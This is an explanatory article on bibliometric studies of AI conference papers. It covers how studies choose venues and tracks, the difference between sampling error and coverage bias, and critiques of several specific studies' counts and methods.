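# Bibliometric studies of AI conference papers: venues, years and representativeness

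## How AI research is published and how it is counted

Bibliometrics measures research through its publications, authors, affiliations and citations. Governments, journalists and researchers rely on it for claims about artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody could make from reading papers alone, such as that one country has overtaken another or that companies produce a growing share of the work. Many studies count only the papers from a handful of annual conferences, because these conferences publish much of the field's best-known work and put their proceedings online, which makes the papers seem easy to count. How well the results represent AI research as a whole depends on where else that research appears.

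### Where AI papers appear

The most prestigious way to publish AI research is in the main track of a leading conference, which comprises its principal reviewed papers and excludes workshops, short papers and special tracks. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed date, reviewers score it, and the organisers accept or reject it. The main track of the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Few people could read all the papers from one year of one conference, so studies either count by computer or read a sample.

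Special tracks run alongside the main one. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists separate tracks for evaluations and datasets and for position papers, each with its own submission portal. Workshops are short meetings on narrower subjects held during the same week. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops out of 454 valid proposals for its 2026 meeting, and it typically leaves each one to issue its own call for papers. Including these papers can noticeably change a study's totals. For example, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, 94 in the main conference and 16 in workshops, so counting the workshop papers raises the centre's output by 17%.

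Journals accept papers all year round, and their referees can require revisions before agreeing to publication. Some journal papers also appear at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers that journals had already accepted in its 2026 programme, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. Anyone studying "papers at NeurIPS" has to decide whether to count these.

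A preprint is a paper that its authors post online, usually on the arXiv server, before peer review or without it. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) allows preprints of submitted work and accepts submissions already presented at a non-archival workshop, which is one that publishes no permanent proceedings. It forbids authors to submit the same work to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. The same research can therefore appear as a preprint, a workshop paper and a main-track paper, and a careless analyst will count it three times.

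Companies can also publish technical reports on their own websites, and developers of large commercial models often describe their models this way. Conference proceedings do not include this work unless the company also submits it to a conference.

### Why computer scientists treat conference papers as finished work

Most sciences, unlike computing, treat a conference talk as a step towards a journal article. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) cites a study that followed 12,000 scientists over five years and found that most of the material they presented at American national meetings later became journal articles. *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) cites a German Research Foundation report that identifies computer science as the only field where conference publications play a central role. In *Unique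 Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), the Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body, tells universities that peer-reviewed conferences are the field's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals".

In 1999 the Computing Research Association published *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a memo by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman that gave three reasons for preferring conference papers to journal articles. A conference paper reached print in seven months, against one or two years for a journal article. Its authors presented it to their peers in person. It also received four or five reviews, where a journal would obtain two or three. The interval is still seven months for NeurIPS 2026, which set a full-paper deadline of 6 May and opens on 6 December. Patterson,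 Snyder and Ullman acknowledged that conference papers suffer from page limits and hurried writing. They also confined the preference to researchers who build and test systems, since theorists had a long tradition of reworking conference papers for journals. Tapolcai and colleagues add that conferences appeal to industry because they present a year's main results in a few days.

Speed and contact with colleagues would appeal to any science, so they don't explain why computing in particular came to prefer conferences to journals. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021), a history thesis on American computing, considers three explanations. The first is that cheaper printing made proceedings easy to distribute in the 1980s. The second is that computing grew so fast that journals ran out of room. Bouma-Sims doubts this, because genetics was also young and fast-moving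 but stayed with journals. The third, which the thesis settles on, is path dependence. Conferences already mattered when the field was small, and the boom of the 1980s entrenched the practice. Part of the evidence comes from interviews with eight professors who took their doctorates in 1980 or 1985, most of whom remembered conferences as important from the start. One recalled that in AI a journal paper was worth perhaps two conference papers at the start of the 1980s, and that the field moved away from journals during the decade. Eight people's memories are weak evidence, but path dependence fits the archival record better than the other two explanations do.

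Some computer scientists have criticised conference reviewing. The blogger jdupuis (2009), in *Conferences vs. journals in computing research*, reproduced much of a letter in which Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, complained that programme committees work under extreme time pressure and that their reviews fall short of careful refereeing. Halpern and Parkes (2011), in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination*, made the narrower point that conference reviewers of theory papers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal referees do.

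A count of journal articles misses conference papers that never reappear in journals, and catches the rest a little later. Kim (2018), in *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science*, collected earlier estimates that between 25% and 33% of sampled conference papers in computer science led to a journal version, and about 30% in computer vision. The figure for medicine is not much higher, at 30% to 50%. Computing differs mainly in that its researchers regard the two thirds or more of conference papers without a journal version as complete publications.

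Kim's study covered 517,763 authors who had published in both conferences and journals, and compared each author's conference papers with their journal papers. The co-authors and title words overlapped little, which suggests that conferences and journals carry largely different work. A study that covers only journals will therefore miss much of computer science. Database studies try to measure how much AI research appears only in journals, since a study that covers only conferences will miss it.

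### The leading conferences

Each study draws up its own list of venues, but the same names recur:

- **NeurIPS**, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems: machine learning in general, with some neuroscience and statistics. Older studies write NIPS.
- **ICML**, the International Conference on Machine Learning: machine learning in general.
- **ICLR**, the International Conference on Learning Representations: chiefly deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.
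- **AAAI**, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence: all of AI.
- **IJCAI**, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence: all of AI.
- **CVPR**, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition: the analysis of images and video.
- **ICCV** and **ECCV**, the International and European Conferences on Computer Vision: the same subject, in alternate years.
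- **ACL**, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics: the processing of human language.
- **EMNLP**, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing: the same subject.
- **KDD**, the Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining: finding patterns in large datasets.

Researchers who study only top-ranked conferences usually do so because they expect the most influential work there. Which of these conferences count as AI is still a matter of judgement. Tapolcai and colleagues count 18, following a list from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and include conferences on robotics, web search and computer graphics. All 18 hold the highest grade, A\*, in CORE, an Australian ranking of computing conferences. They estimate that conferences with this grade publish only 6% of conference papers in computing.

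Besides these venues, there are many smaller meetings. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) pointed travellers to two of them, the Asian Conference on Machine Learning and the Australasian Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The Australasian conference held its 39th edition in 2026, one fewer than NeurIPS, but it seldom figures in claims about the state of AI research.

### What bibliometricians count

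A publication database catalogues papers from many venues and records at least each paper's title, authors, year and venue. Web of Science and Scopus are the established commercial databases. OpenAlex is free and replaced the discontinued Microsoft Academic Graph, while dblp is a free bibliography of computer science only. Google Scholar covers more than Web of Science and Scopus in many fields, but Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, noted that no list of its sources exists and that researchers can query it only through its search page.

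Counts of AI papers also depend on what each database covers and how it labels papers. Kim notes that Web of Science and Scopus had concentrated on journals and began to index conference proceedings only around the mid-2000s, so a rise in conference papers across those years may partly reflect the change in coverage. dblp puts workshops and conferences in one category, as Bouma-Sims found, and labels unreviewed arXiv preprints as journal papers. Kim removed the preprints before counting, partly because many duplicated published papers.

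From these records bibliometricians count four things:

- **Papers**, the basic unit. The track matters here. When Tapolcai and colleagues collected Hungarian papers at highly ranked conferences, they had to filter by hand, because many authors list workshop and poster material as main-conference papers.
- **Authors**, whom a computer must first tell apart. dblp attaches numbers to people who share a name such as Wei Wang.
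- **Affiliations**, the institutions that authors print beneath their names. Studies of countries and companies depend on them. Tapolcai and colleagues treat a paper as Hungarian if at least one author gives a Hungarian affiliation. By the same logic a company-involved paper is one with at least one author from a company, even if the other nine work at universities. Under such a rule a paper with authors in three countries adds one to each country's total, and the national totals sum to more than the number of papers.
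- **Citations**, the later papers that list a given paper among their references. A database can count only the citations in papers it has catalogued.

### Sampling error and coverage bias

Every count has a target population, the body of research that the conclusion is about, such as all AI research of a decade. Researchers take the papers they count from a sampling frame, such as the proceedings of five conferences. Representativeness is how closely a sample matches its target population on the property under study. A sample can match well on one property, such as the average number of authors, and badly on another, such as the share of papers with company involvement.

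Two different errors can separate the published figure from the true one. Sampling error is the chance error from examining only some papers of a frame. If a researcher draws n papers at random and finds the property in a share p of them, the 95% sampling error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's share and the share in the whole frame over repeated draws. For reasonably large samples, about 95% of draws give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the whole-frame share. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it requires four times as many papers.

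Coverage bias arises when work outside the frame differs from work inside it. Let W be the part of the target population that lies inside the frame. The true value for the population is then W × frame value + (1−W) × outside value. Subtracting that from the frame value gives the bias:

(1−W) × (frame value − outside value)

The number of papers examined, n, does not occur in this formula.

As an invented example, suppose AI researchers published 500,000 papers in a decade and 100,000 of them appeared at the conferences in the frame, so that W is 0.2. Companies took part in 40% of the papers inside the frame and 10% of those outside. The true share for all AI research is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%. The coverage bias is 0.8 × (40 − 10), or 24 percentage points.

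| Papers examined | Expected result | 95% sampling error | Coverage bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | ±9.6 points | +24 points |
| 1,000 | 40% | ±3.0 points | +24 points |
| 50,000 | 40% | ±0.4 points | +24 points |

With 100 papers, the share is probably between 30% and 50%. With 50,000, the range narrows to between 39.6% and 40.4%. The true range is narrower still, because the formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the set of papers it is drawn from. A count of every paper at the chosen venues has no sampling error. The larger sample gives an excellent estimate for those conferences, but as an estimate for AI research it is as wrong as the smaller sample's, even though it looks far more reliable.

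The same formula also shows when a narrow frame does little or no harm. If companies took part in 38% of the outside papers instead of 10%, the bias would be 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 points, even though the frame still held only a fifth of the literature. A researcher who claims only that 40% of papers at these conferences involve companies has no coverage bias, because the frame and the target population are the same.

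In practice, the outside value is the hard term to estimate. Researchers can calculate sampling error from the papers they have, but to estimate coverage bias they need data on papers they left out. They also need to decide what counts as AI research, since W shrinks as they include preprints, regional conferences or medical articles that apply a neural network.

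## Complete counts of a few leading conferences

The most common bibliometric design in AI includes every paper that a few chosen conferences accepted over several years. This removes sampling error but does not reduce coverage bias. Language models have made such complete counts cheap. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of whether authors share their code and data, used a model to process 56,800 papers, after ruling out Google and OpenAI models whose input would have cost more than $300.

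### How researchers make a complete count

Many researchers take their list of venues from an existing source. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 conferences from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers at selected conferences. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 from the same site. Other researchers set their own criteria. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) covers the 11 conferences that had published the most papers in recent years. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) covers AAAI and IJCAI, chosen because both have "AI" in their names. All these lists leave out journals and papers that exist only as preprints.

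No single archive holds every conference, so researchers collect titles and abstracts from OpenReview (ICLR's reviewing website), the ACL Anthology (a free archive of research on human language) and the conferences' own proceedings pages. For *Whose Safety?*, a count of AI safety and ethics papers, Silva (2026) collected 69,344 papers from such sources and discarded only 54 for lack of a usable abstract.

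Matching papers by DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, loses far more of them. Li and colleagues took DOIs from dblp, looked them up in OpenAlex, and got 23,135 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2000 and mid-2024. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, used the official proceedings and found 26,392 at ICLR and NeurIPS alone between 2014 and 2024. For ACL, EMNLP and the North American language conference NAACL, Li and colleagues have 7,280 papers, while Ma, Yao and colleagues have 14,611. A likely cause is that some conferences, including ICLR and ICML, do not give their papers DOIs. SIGIR and WWW, two conferences on search and the web, have a publisher that does, and they supply 23,025 papers to Li and colleagues' dataset, almost as many as the three machine-learning conferences together. The dataset also counts a whole volume of SIGIR proceedings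 as a single paper, which is among its fastest-cited.

Researchers then decide which tracks to keep. Silva drops workshops, demonstrations, datasets-and-benchmarks papers and Findings, a companion series for language papers that passed review but were not accepted to the main conference. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) also study safety and ethics, but they keep workshops, demonstrations and tutorials that appear in the proceedings. They exclude preprints, partly because they thought it infeasible to search arXiv for all relevant work. Keeping fewer tracks makes years and venues easier to compare, but Ma and colleagues, who keep only long main-track papers, concede that this choice "may omit certain forms of early-stage or exploratory research".

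A study of countries or companies also requires the authors' affiliations. Yamauchi and Katsurai took these from the PDFs because databases often lack conference papers or their affiliations. Their software extracted 25,581 different affiliation strings, since one university may appear under many spellings, with or without a department and a street address. A second program matched 22,408 of these to a public register of research organisations, which reduced them to 2,648 names. Where the register did not settle whether an institution was a company, three automatic methods classified it, and four people took about 35 hours to resolve by hand the 1,842 cases where the methods disagreed. Xia and colleagues began with OpenAlex and used a language model to find missing affiliations on the papers' first pages.

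Finally, missing papers distort results most when researchers use yearly counts to compute growth. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, collected 104,482 papers from 22 conferences and measured how fast each topic grew between 2023 and 2025. Their corpus shrinks from 20,944 papers in 2023 to 18,145 in 2025, while the output of Silva's ten conferences nearly doubles. It includes 2,871 computer-vision papers for 2025, but Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,862 at CVPR alone. ICCV 2025 is therefore almost certainly missing, and a vision topic may appear to be declining when it is not. The corpus also has a gap in its first year, 2020, with only 264 papers from five machine-learning conferences, whereas Silva counts 3,669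 at three of them.

### Ten studies compared

| Study | Venues | Years | Papers | Left out within those venues | Population named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, AAAI, IJCAI, ICLR, NeurIPS | 2014–2024 | 60,406 | Short papers, Findings, workshops | Leading AI conferences |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2017–2025 | 80,814 | Findings, workshops (but see below) | AI research |
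| Azad and Banu | NeurIPS, AAAI, ICML, ICLR, IJCAI, CVPR, ICCV, EMNLP, ACL, KDD, CHI | 2014–2023 | 87,137 | None stated | AI conferences; in the discussion, AI research |
| Xia and colleagues | 77 computer science conferences | 2019–2024 | 168,331, of which 16,193 on language models | None stated | Research on large language models |
| Li and colleagues | AAAI, IJCAI, CVPR, ECCV, ICCV, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, SIGIR, WWW | 2000–mid-2024 | 106,622 | Workshops, posters, papers of six pages or fewer | Artificial intelligence and its subfields |
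| Xue and colleagues | 22, including all the above except SIGIR, WWW, KDD and CHI | 2020–2025 | 104,482 | None stated | AI research |
| Silva | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and three ethics conferences | 2020–2025 | 69,290 | Findings, workshops, demonstrations, datasets and benchmarks | AI safety and ethics research |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12: four on AI, five on language, three on safety and ethics | To 2025 | 102,329 | Preprints | AI safety and ethics research |
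| *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* | AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI, NeurIPS | 2014–2024 | 56,800 | None stated | AI research |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | AAAI, IJCAI | 2010–2023 | 20,549 | Sister conferences in the same proceedings | The field of AI |

NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI each appear in eight of the nine studies other than Roytburg and Miller's, and ICML, IJCAI and ACL each appear in seven. CVPR appears in only five, although it publishes more papers than ACL's main conference. Data mining, information retrieval, robotics and human-computer interaction (the subject of CHI) each appear in two. No study in the table includes a journal or a smaller meeting such as the Asian Conference on Machine Learning. Because the lists overlap so heavily, two studies that agree have often counted the same papers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

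Only three of the ten titles mention conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban's study and the reproducibility study each use data from five venues, but their titles refer to AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses data from top AI conferences, but its title refers to AI papers. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, avoids such broad wording by including "Top AI Conferences" in its title. Khanbayov and Kurban do name all five venues in their abstract, and Xue and colleagues give the number of theirs, so an attentive reader can see that the data are narrower than the titles suggest, though someone who repeats only the headline finding will probably omit this qualification.

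### Citations and the growth of conferences

ACL accepted 173 long papers in 2015 and 865 in 2024. Ma and colleagues asked whether such growth had diluted the conferences' influence and whether ACL still led research on language. They took the titles of 60,406 long papers from the official proceedings, matched 99.3% to citation records in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, and filled the gaps from OpenAlex.

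ACL leads the three language conferences on most measures. Its median paper had 32 citations, against 26 at NAACL and 20 at EMNLP, and 1.09% of its papers had at least a thousand, against roughly 0.75% at the other two. NAACL had a higher mean than ACL, 163 to 98, but a few very highly cited papers can raise the mean of a small conference. Among all seven venues, ICLR had the highest median (35) and mean (230), while IJCAI had the lowest mean (37). ICML and the vision conferences are missing, so the ranking does not show where ACL stands among AI conferences in general.

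To judge the effect of growth, Ma and colleagues devised a measure that they call quality-quantity elasticity (QQE):

QQE = (Cₜ / Cₜ₋₁) ÷ (Nₜ / Nₜ₋₁)

Nₜ is the number of papers a conference accepted in year t, and Cₜ is the number of citations that all its papers, old and new, received that year. A value of the measure above 1 means that citations grew faster than papers. The measure declines over the decade at all seven conferences, and the researchers conclude that the conferences' influence has not grown in proportion to their size.

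Much of the decline occurs because the dataset starts in 2014, so only one year's papers can attract citations in that year, two years' papers in 2015 and three in 2016. If a conference accepted the same number of papers every year, and each paper attracted the same number of citations every year, the conference's citations would double in 2015, grow by half in 2016 and grow by only a tenth in 2024. Its QQE would therefore fall from 2 to 1.1, although neither its size nor the quality of its papers had changed. The real data follow the same pattern. ACL's citations rose almost fivefold in 2015, from 495 to 2,440, and by 17% in 2024. Ma and colleagues also found that, in eight of nine research fields, QQE was lower in years with more papers. This adds little, because any quantity that rises through a decade correlates negatively with one that falls.

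The paper also gets some details wrong. The formula cannot produce a negative number, but the researchers put a minus sign on years in which a conference shrank. In 2024 ACL published 5% fewer papers and gathered 17% more citations, a good result by the paper's own reasoning, but its score of −1.23 appears on the graph as a steep decline. For ACL in 2021 the table has 0.001 where the formula gives 1.24. Correcting that value raises ACL's average from 1.46, the lowest of the seven, to 1.59, above AAAI's. These errors don't affect the medians, and the count of papers looks sound.

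### Topics that surge

Khanbayov and Kurban asked whether topics in AI grow gradually or in jumps. They took 80,814 papers from five conferences rather than searching a database for AI terms, because so many disciplines now mention AI that a search would have returned many peripheral papers. A program extracted key phrases from titles and authors' keywords and merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model".

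Papers with a key phrase containing "language model" numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban call these jumps phase transitions, by analogy with abrupt changes in physics. They contrast them with the steadier growth of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Papers on reinforcement learning rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. The total number of papers at the five conferences grew eightfold over the same years, so reinforcement learning's share stayed at about 6%.

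How sudden the surge in language-model papers looks depends partly on how researchers identify them. Xia and colleagues used a language model to judge titles and abstracts, since a relevant paper may contain none of the expected keywords. In their wider set of venues, they found 1,105 papers in 2020 and 2,027 in 2022, and the total never grew by more than 2.2 times in a year. The growth is steep, but it starts earlier and has no obvious break.

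Khanbayov and Kurban describe their data as main-track papers only, but their ACL counts probably also include Findings papers, workshop papers or both. Their yearly totals for NeurIPS and ICLR match Silva's almost exactly. For ACL, however, they count 3,113 papers in 2023 and 4,547 in 2025, while Silva counts 1,072 and 1,698. The surplus from 2020 to 2025 is about 9,300 papers, more than a tenth of their whole dataset, and it comes from the conference where language models are most prominent.

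Khanbayov and Kurban then tested whether early data could have predicted the surges. They flagged a topic if it was new, had recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, had appeared at three or more of the five venues and had between 5 and 300 papers a year. They set these thresholds using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which topics had at least tripled by 2025. Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 (27%) had tripled, compared with 30 of all 223 (13.5%). The same criteria give 126 candidates for surges after 2025, including reasoning, AI agents and world models (systems that predict how their surroundings will change).

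Picking a flagged topic therefore doubled the chance of finding one that tripled its papers, though the test was somewhat generous. The researchers chose their four criteria after examining five past surges, some of which, including the surge in language models, happened during the test period. Tripling was also easier than it sounds, because the five conferences grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. A topic could triple its papers by increasing its share of the total by about a third.

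Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that their exclusions "may undercount nascent topics that first appear at satellite venues", which is a serious gap in a method meant to spot topics early. They plan to add workshops, Findings, EMNLP, ICCV and AAAI for "a more comprehensive picture of the full AI research landscape".

### Very prolific authors

Azad and Banu counted authors as well as papers. They define a prolific author as one with at least five papers at one conference in one year. They based this threshold on IJCAI, which limits each author to eight submissions, of which they estimate reviewers accept at most five.

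NeurIPS 2023 had more than 13,000 authors, over 250 of them prolific. That year, one person published more than 80 papers across the 11 conferences. Prolific authors made up 1% of all authors at CVPR 2023 and co-wrote more than half of the papers. At IJCAI, they co-wrote fewer than 3% of the papers in recent years.

Azad and Banu compare this concentration with the share of new wealth that goes to the richest 1%. The comparison overstates the concentration, because a dollar has one owner and a paper usually has several authors. A paper with one prolific author and nine others counts in full towards the 1%, and by the same rule the other 99% of authors also contributed to most of the papers. A fixed threshold for counting an author as prolific is also easier to reach at a large conference. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 2,352 papers at CVPR 2023, while Ma and colleagues found 639 at IJCAI. IJCAI's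 submission limit may well explain some of the contrast in prolific authors, as Azad and Banu suggest, but its smaller size would produce some of it anyway.

The paper does not describe how it separates authors who share a name. Merging several people into one would make some authors look falsely prolific, which would especially distort a count of the year's most productive individual. The paper has no limitations section. Its title mentions only conferences, but the discussion warns about equity in AI research as a whole. The data exclude researchers who never get a paper into these 11 conferences, and they are among the people who matter most to that question.

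### Language-model papers in 77 conferences

Xia and colleagues gathered 168,331 papers from 77 conferences in AI, computer systems, theory and interdisciplinary areas such as robotics. They used Llama 3.1, a small open language model from Meta, to identify papers about language models from their titles and abstracts. This yielded 16,193 papers, with the annual number rising from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024. They covered many conferences because, they argue, relying on a single source risks "introducing biases toward certain topics or trends". One earlier study had covered 16,979 arXiv preprints on large language models, and others had relied on the ACL Anthology.

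The wider frame let the researchers trace the spread of language models into software engineering, robotics and computer chip design, and find that conferences on the theory of computing had hardly any papers on language models. They could also rank institutions and countries. Google came first or second among institutions every year from 2019 to 2023, and by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua and Zhejiang had moved up. Among countries, the United States and China held the first two places throughout.

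These rankings are less broad than one would expect from the number 77, because ACL, EMNLP and NAACL supply 9,276 of the 16,193 papers (57%). The rankings therefore largely describe research on language processing. The way the papers were collected probably inflates that share. Xia and colleagues report what proportion of ACL's papers concerned language models each year, and applying those proportions to the main-conference totals in other studies gives about 1,700 papers. They have 4,307, which suggests that they also included Findings or workshop papers. This would raise the rank of institutions that are strong in language research.

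The objection that Xia and colleagues raised against the old sampling frames also applies to their new one. They replaced preprints with papers that passed review at prestigious computing conferences. They report that the arXiv study found a growing influx of researchers from outside language processing and a shift towards the effects of language models on society. Such work may well appear in medical, legal or social-science journals, and none of the 77 venues is a journal. Their paper has no limitations section and reports no test of how accurately Llama sorted the papers.

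### Completeness and representativeness

A careful complete count answers questions about the conferences themselves, such as how fast NeurIPS has grown or how often its authors cite one another. Sampling has no advantage for these questions. Silva found 3,218 main-track papers at NeurIPS in 2023, as did Khanbayov and Kurban, while Ma and colleagues found 3,229. Errors in sorting papers by topic or affiliation remain, but researchers can measure them by checking a few hundred papers by hand.

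A complete count of papers at one conference is not a reliable guide to other conferences. According to Xia and colleagues, language models were the subject of 67% of papers at ACL in 2024, 21% at NeurIPS and 8% at CVPR. Using the ACL share to estimate CVPR's would give a figure 59 percentage points too high. A pooled share for all three would depend on how many papers each conference accepted.

Conferences also differ from the rest of the literature in the topics they cover. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) compares journal articles with conference papers across 150 topics. Journal articles more often cover fuzzy logic, which handles statements that are partly true, and expert systems, which apply rules supplied by specialists. Conference papers more often cover robotics and deep learning. Even a complete count of conference papers will therefore understate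 fuzzy logic and expert systems.

Researchers seldom test whether the papers at the venues they study resemble those published elsewhere. Li and colleagues discuss at length how OpenAlex confuses authors and splits citations, but their limitations section does not mention the choice of 13 conferences. Silva does list the omission of "workshops, journals, preprints, and industry reports" as a limitation. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which samples papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR, describes these venues as "a representative snapshot" of current trends and points to their influence and popularity. Influence may be a good reason to study a venue, but showing that its papers are representative requires comparing them with papers published elsewhere.

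## The argument for studying only leading conferences

Researchers who count papers only at leading conferences argue that these conferences set the direction of research, that their papers attract a large share of all citations, that a list of venues separates AI from other subjects more cleanly than a keyword search does, and that reviewers have already removed the weak papers. All of these arguments for studying leading conferences are also reasons to expect the papers there to differ from AI research as a whole.

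### Setting the research agenda

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 computing conferences, ten of them on AI, and concluded that large companies and elite universities were crowding out other universities. They acknowledge in their limitations section that they cover only top venues, but argue that the research agenda "is often decided at such top venues", citing a 2010 study by Freyne and colleagues. They add that AI research as a whole may take a direction that serves society poorly if many universities lose their place at these venues.

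Recent history gives this argument some support. Ahmed and Wahed date the boom in deep learning from 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics processors won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with results that surprised many specialists. Its designers published it at NIPS the same year, so reading those proceedings would have been a good way to learn where AI was heading. But this is one famous case picked in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often decisive papers appear at leading conferences.

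The study cited for this argument is weaker support than it seems. Freyne, Coyle and colleagues (2010), in *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science*, wanted to persuade other scientists to take conference papers seriously. They scored 15 conferences and 15 journals in AI and machine learning by their Google Scholar citations, using 8,764 papers published around 2000 to 2003. AAAI led the conferences with 20, followed by IJCAI with 17, while the leading journals, including *Machine Learning* and the *Journal of the ACM*, scored 30 or more. The best conferences matched middle-ranking journals and beat those in the bottom half of the standard journal ranking.

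If citations measure influence on the research agenda, the best journals of that period had more influence than the best conferences, and Ahmed and Wahed left out every journal. The data predate deep learning, so conferences may well have overtaken journals since. But citations are only indirect evidence of influence on the agenda, and a better test would trace whether new topics appear at leading conferences before they spread elsewhere. Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that some topics start at workshops and smaller venues, which would mean that leading conferences sometimes pick up topics from elsewhere.

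Even if leading conferences set the agenda, a study of them measures influence over the field rather than the field as a whole. A university whose papers no longer appear at ten leading conferences has lost influence, but it may still publish as much AI research as before in journals and at smaller meetings. We cannot tell from Ahmed and Wahed's data whether it does.

### Citations concentrated in a few venues

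The best-known figures on concentration come from the team that ran Microsoft Academic Graph. In an appendix to the AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, they put the output of the top 20 AI conferences at 103,000 papers, or 13.7% of all AI conference papers. Those papers had received 7.15 million citations, or 47% of the total. The figures for the other conferences follow by subtraction:

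| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 conferences | 103,000 | 7.15 million | 69 |
| Other AI conferences | about 649,000 | about 8.1 million | about 12 |

Papers at top-20 conferences thus averaged about 5.6 times as many citations as papers at other AI conferences. The typical difference may be smaller, since a few very highly cited papers can greatly raise an average.

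These figures are almost certainly totals for all years up to 2020, although the appendix presents them as figures for 2020 alone. If 20 conferences had published 103,000 papers in one year, they would have averaged more than 5,000 each, but Khanbayov and Kurban count 1,898 at NeurIPS in 2020. The papers also could not have averaged 69 citations each within months of publication. The figures therefore cover several decades of conference papers, most of them written before the recent growth of the field, and don't show the state of AI publishing today.

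Studying only leading conferences also leaves out journals. The AI Index describes journals as the most common type of AI publication in the database, so the top 20 conferences probably accounted for less than 7% of journal and conference papers combined. Even among conference papers, more than half of the citations went to papers from outside the top 20.

Because citations are concentrated in the leading conferences, studying only those conferences is easier to defend when the question is about influence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that companies took part in 40% of papers at the top 20 conferences and 10% of papers at the others. As an estimate for all AI conference papers, 40% is too high by 0.863 × 30, or 26 percentage points. Now suppose the researcher wants the share of citations that went to company-involved papers, and that the same 40% and 10% apply to citations. The top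 20 then have a weight of 47%, their share of citations, instead of 13.7%, their share of papers, so the bias falls to 0.53 × 30, or 16 points, which is still a large error.

The bias in the example would almost disappear if citations were more concentrated in the leading venues. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) chose ten venues in each of six areas of computing and report that these receive more than 88% of the citations in each area. With a weight of 88%, the bias would drop below 4 points.

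They do not define the total. Their graph plots cumulative citations against the number of "top venues considered", which suggests that the total includes only the leading venues they examined. They took their venues from Google Scholar, which lists only 20 in each area. If those 20 make up the total, the figure means only that the first ten venues on a list of the most cited hold most of that list's citations, and it leaves out the hundreds of venues below them. Five of the ten AI venues are also journals, among them *Neurocomputing* and *Expert Systems with Applications*. The figure therefore supports studying a short list of venues but counts against leaving journals off it.

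Using citation counts to justify these lists is also circular. The Microsoft team picked its top 20 partly for citations and partly for prestige, and Septiandri and colleagues picked theirs entirely by a citation index. Venues chosen for their citations will have many citations, so the counts, though correct, are not independent evidence that the list is a good one. The same problem affects any study that chooses venues by citations and then reports that the papers it found are unusually influential.

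Citations may reflect the venue's standing as well as the paper's merit. Freyne and colleagues compared the US-centred AAAI with its European counterpart, ECAI. The two conferences covered the same subject and had similar rejection rates, but AAAI had a citation score of 20 and ECAI 7. ICML likewise attracted twice as many citations as ECML, a European machine learning conference that was about as selective. Across 23 conference meetings, the correlation between rejection rate and citation score was 0.54, so rejection rates accounted for less than a third of the variation in citations.

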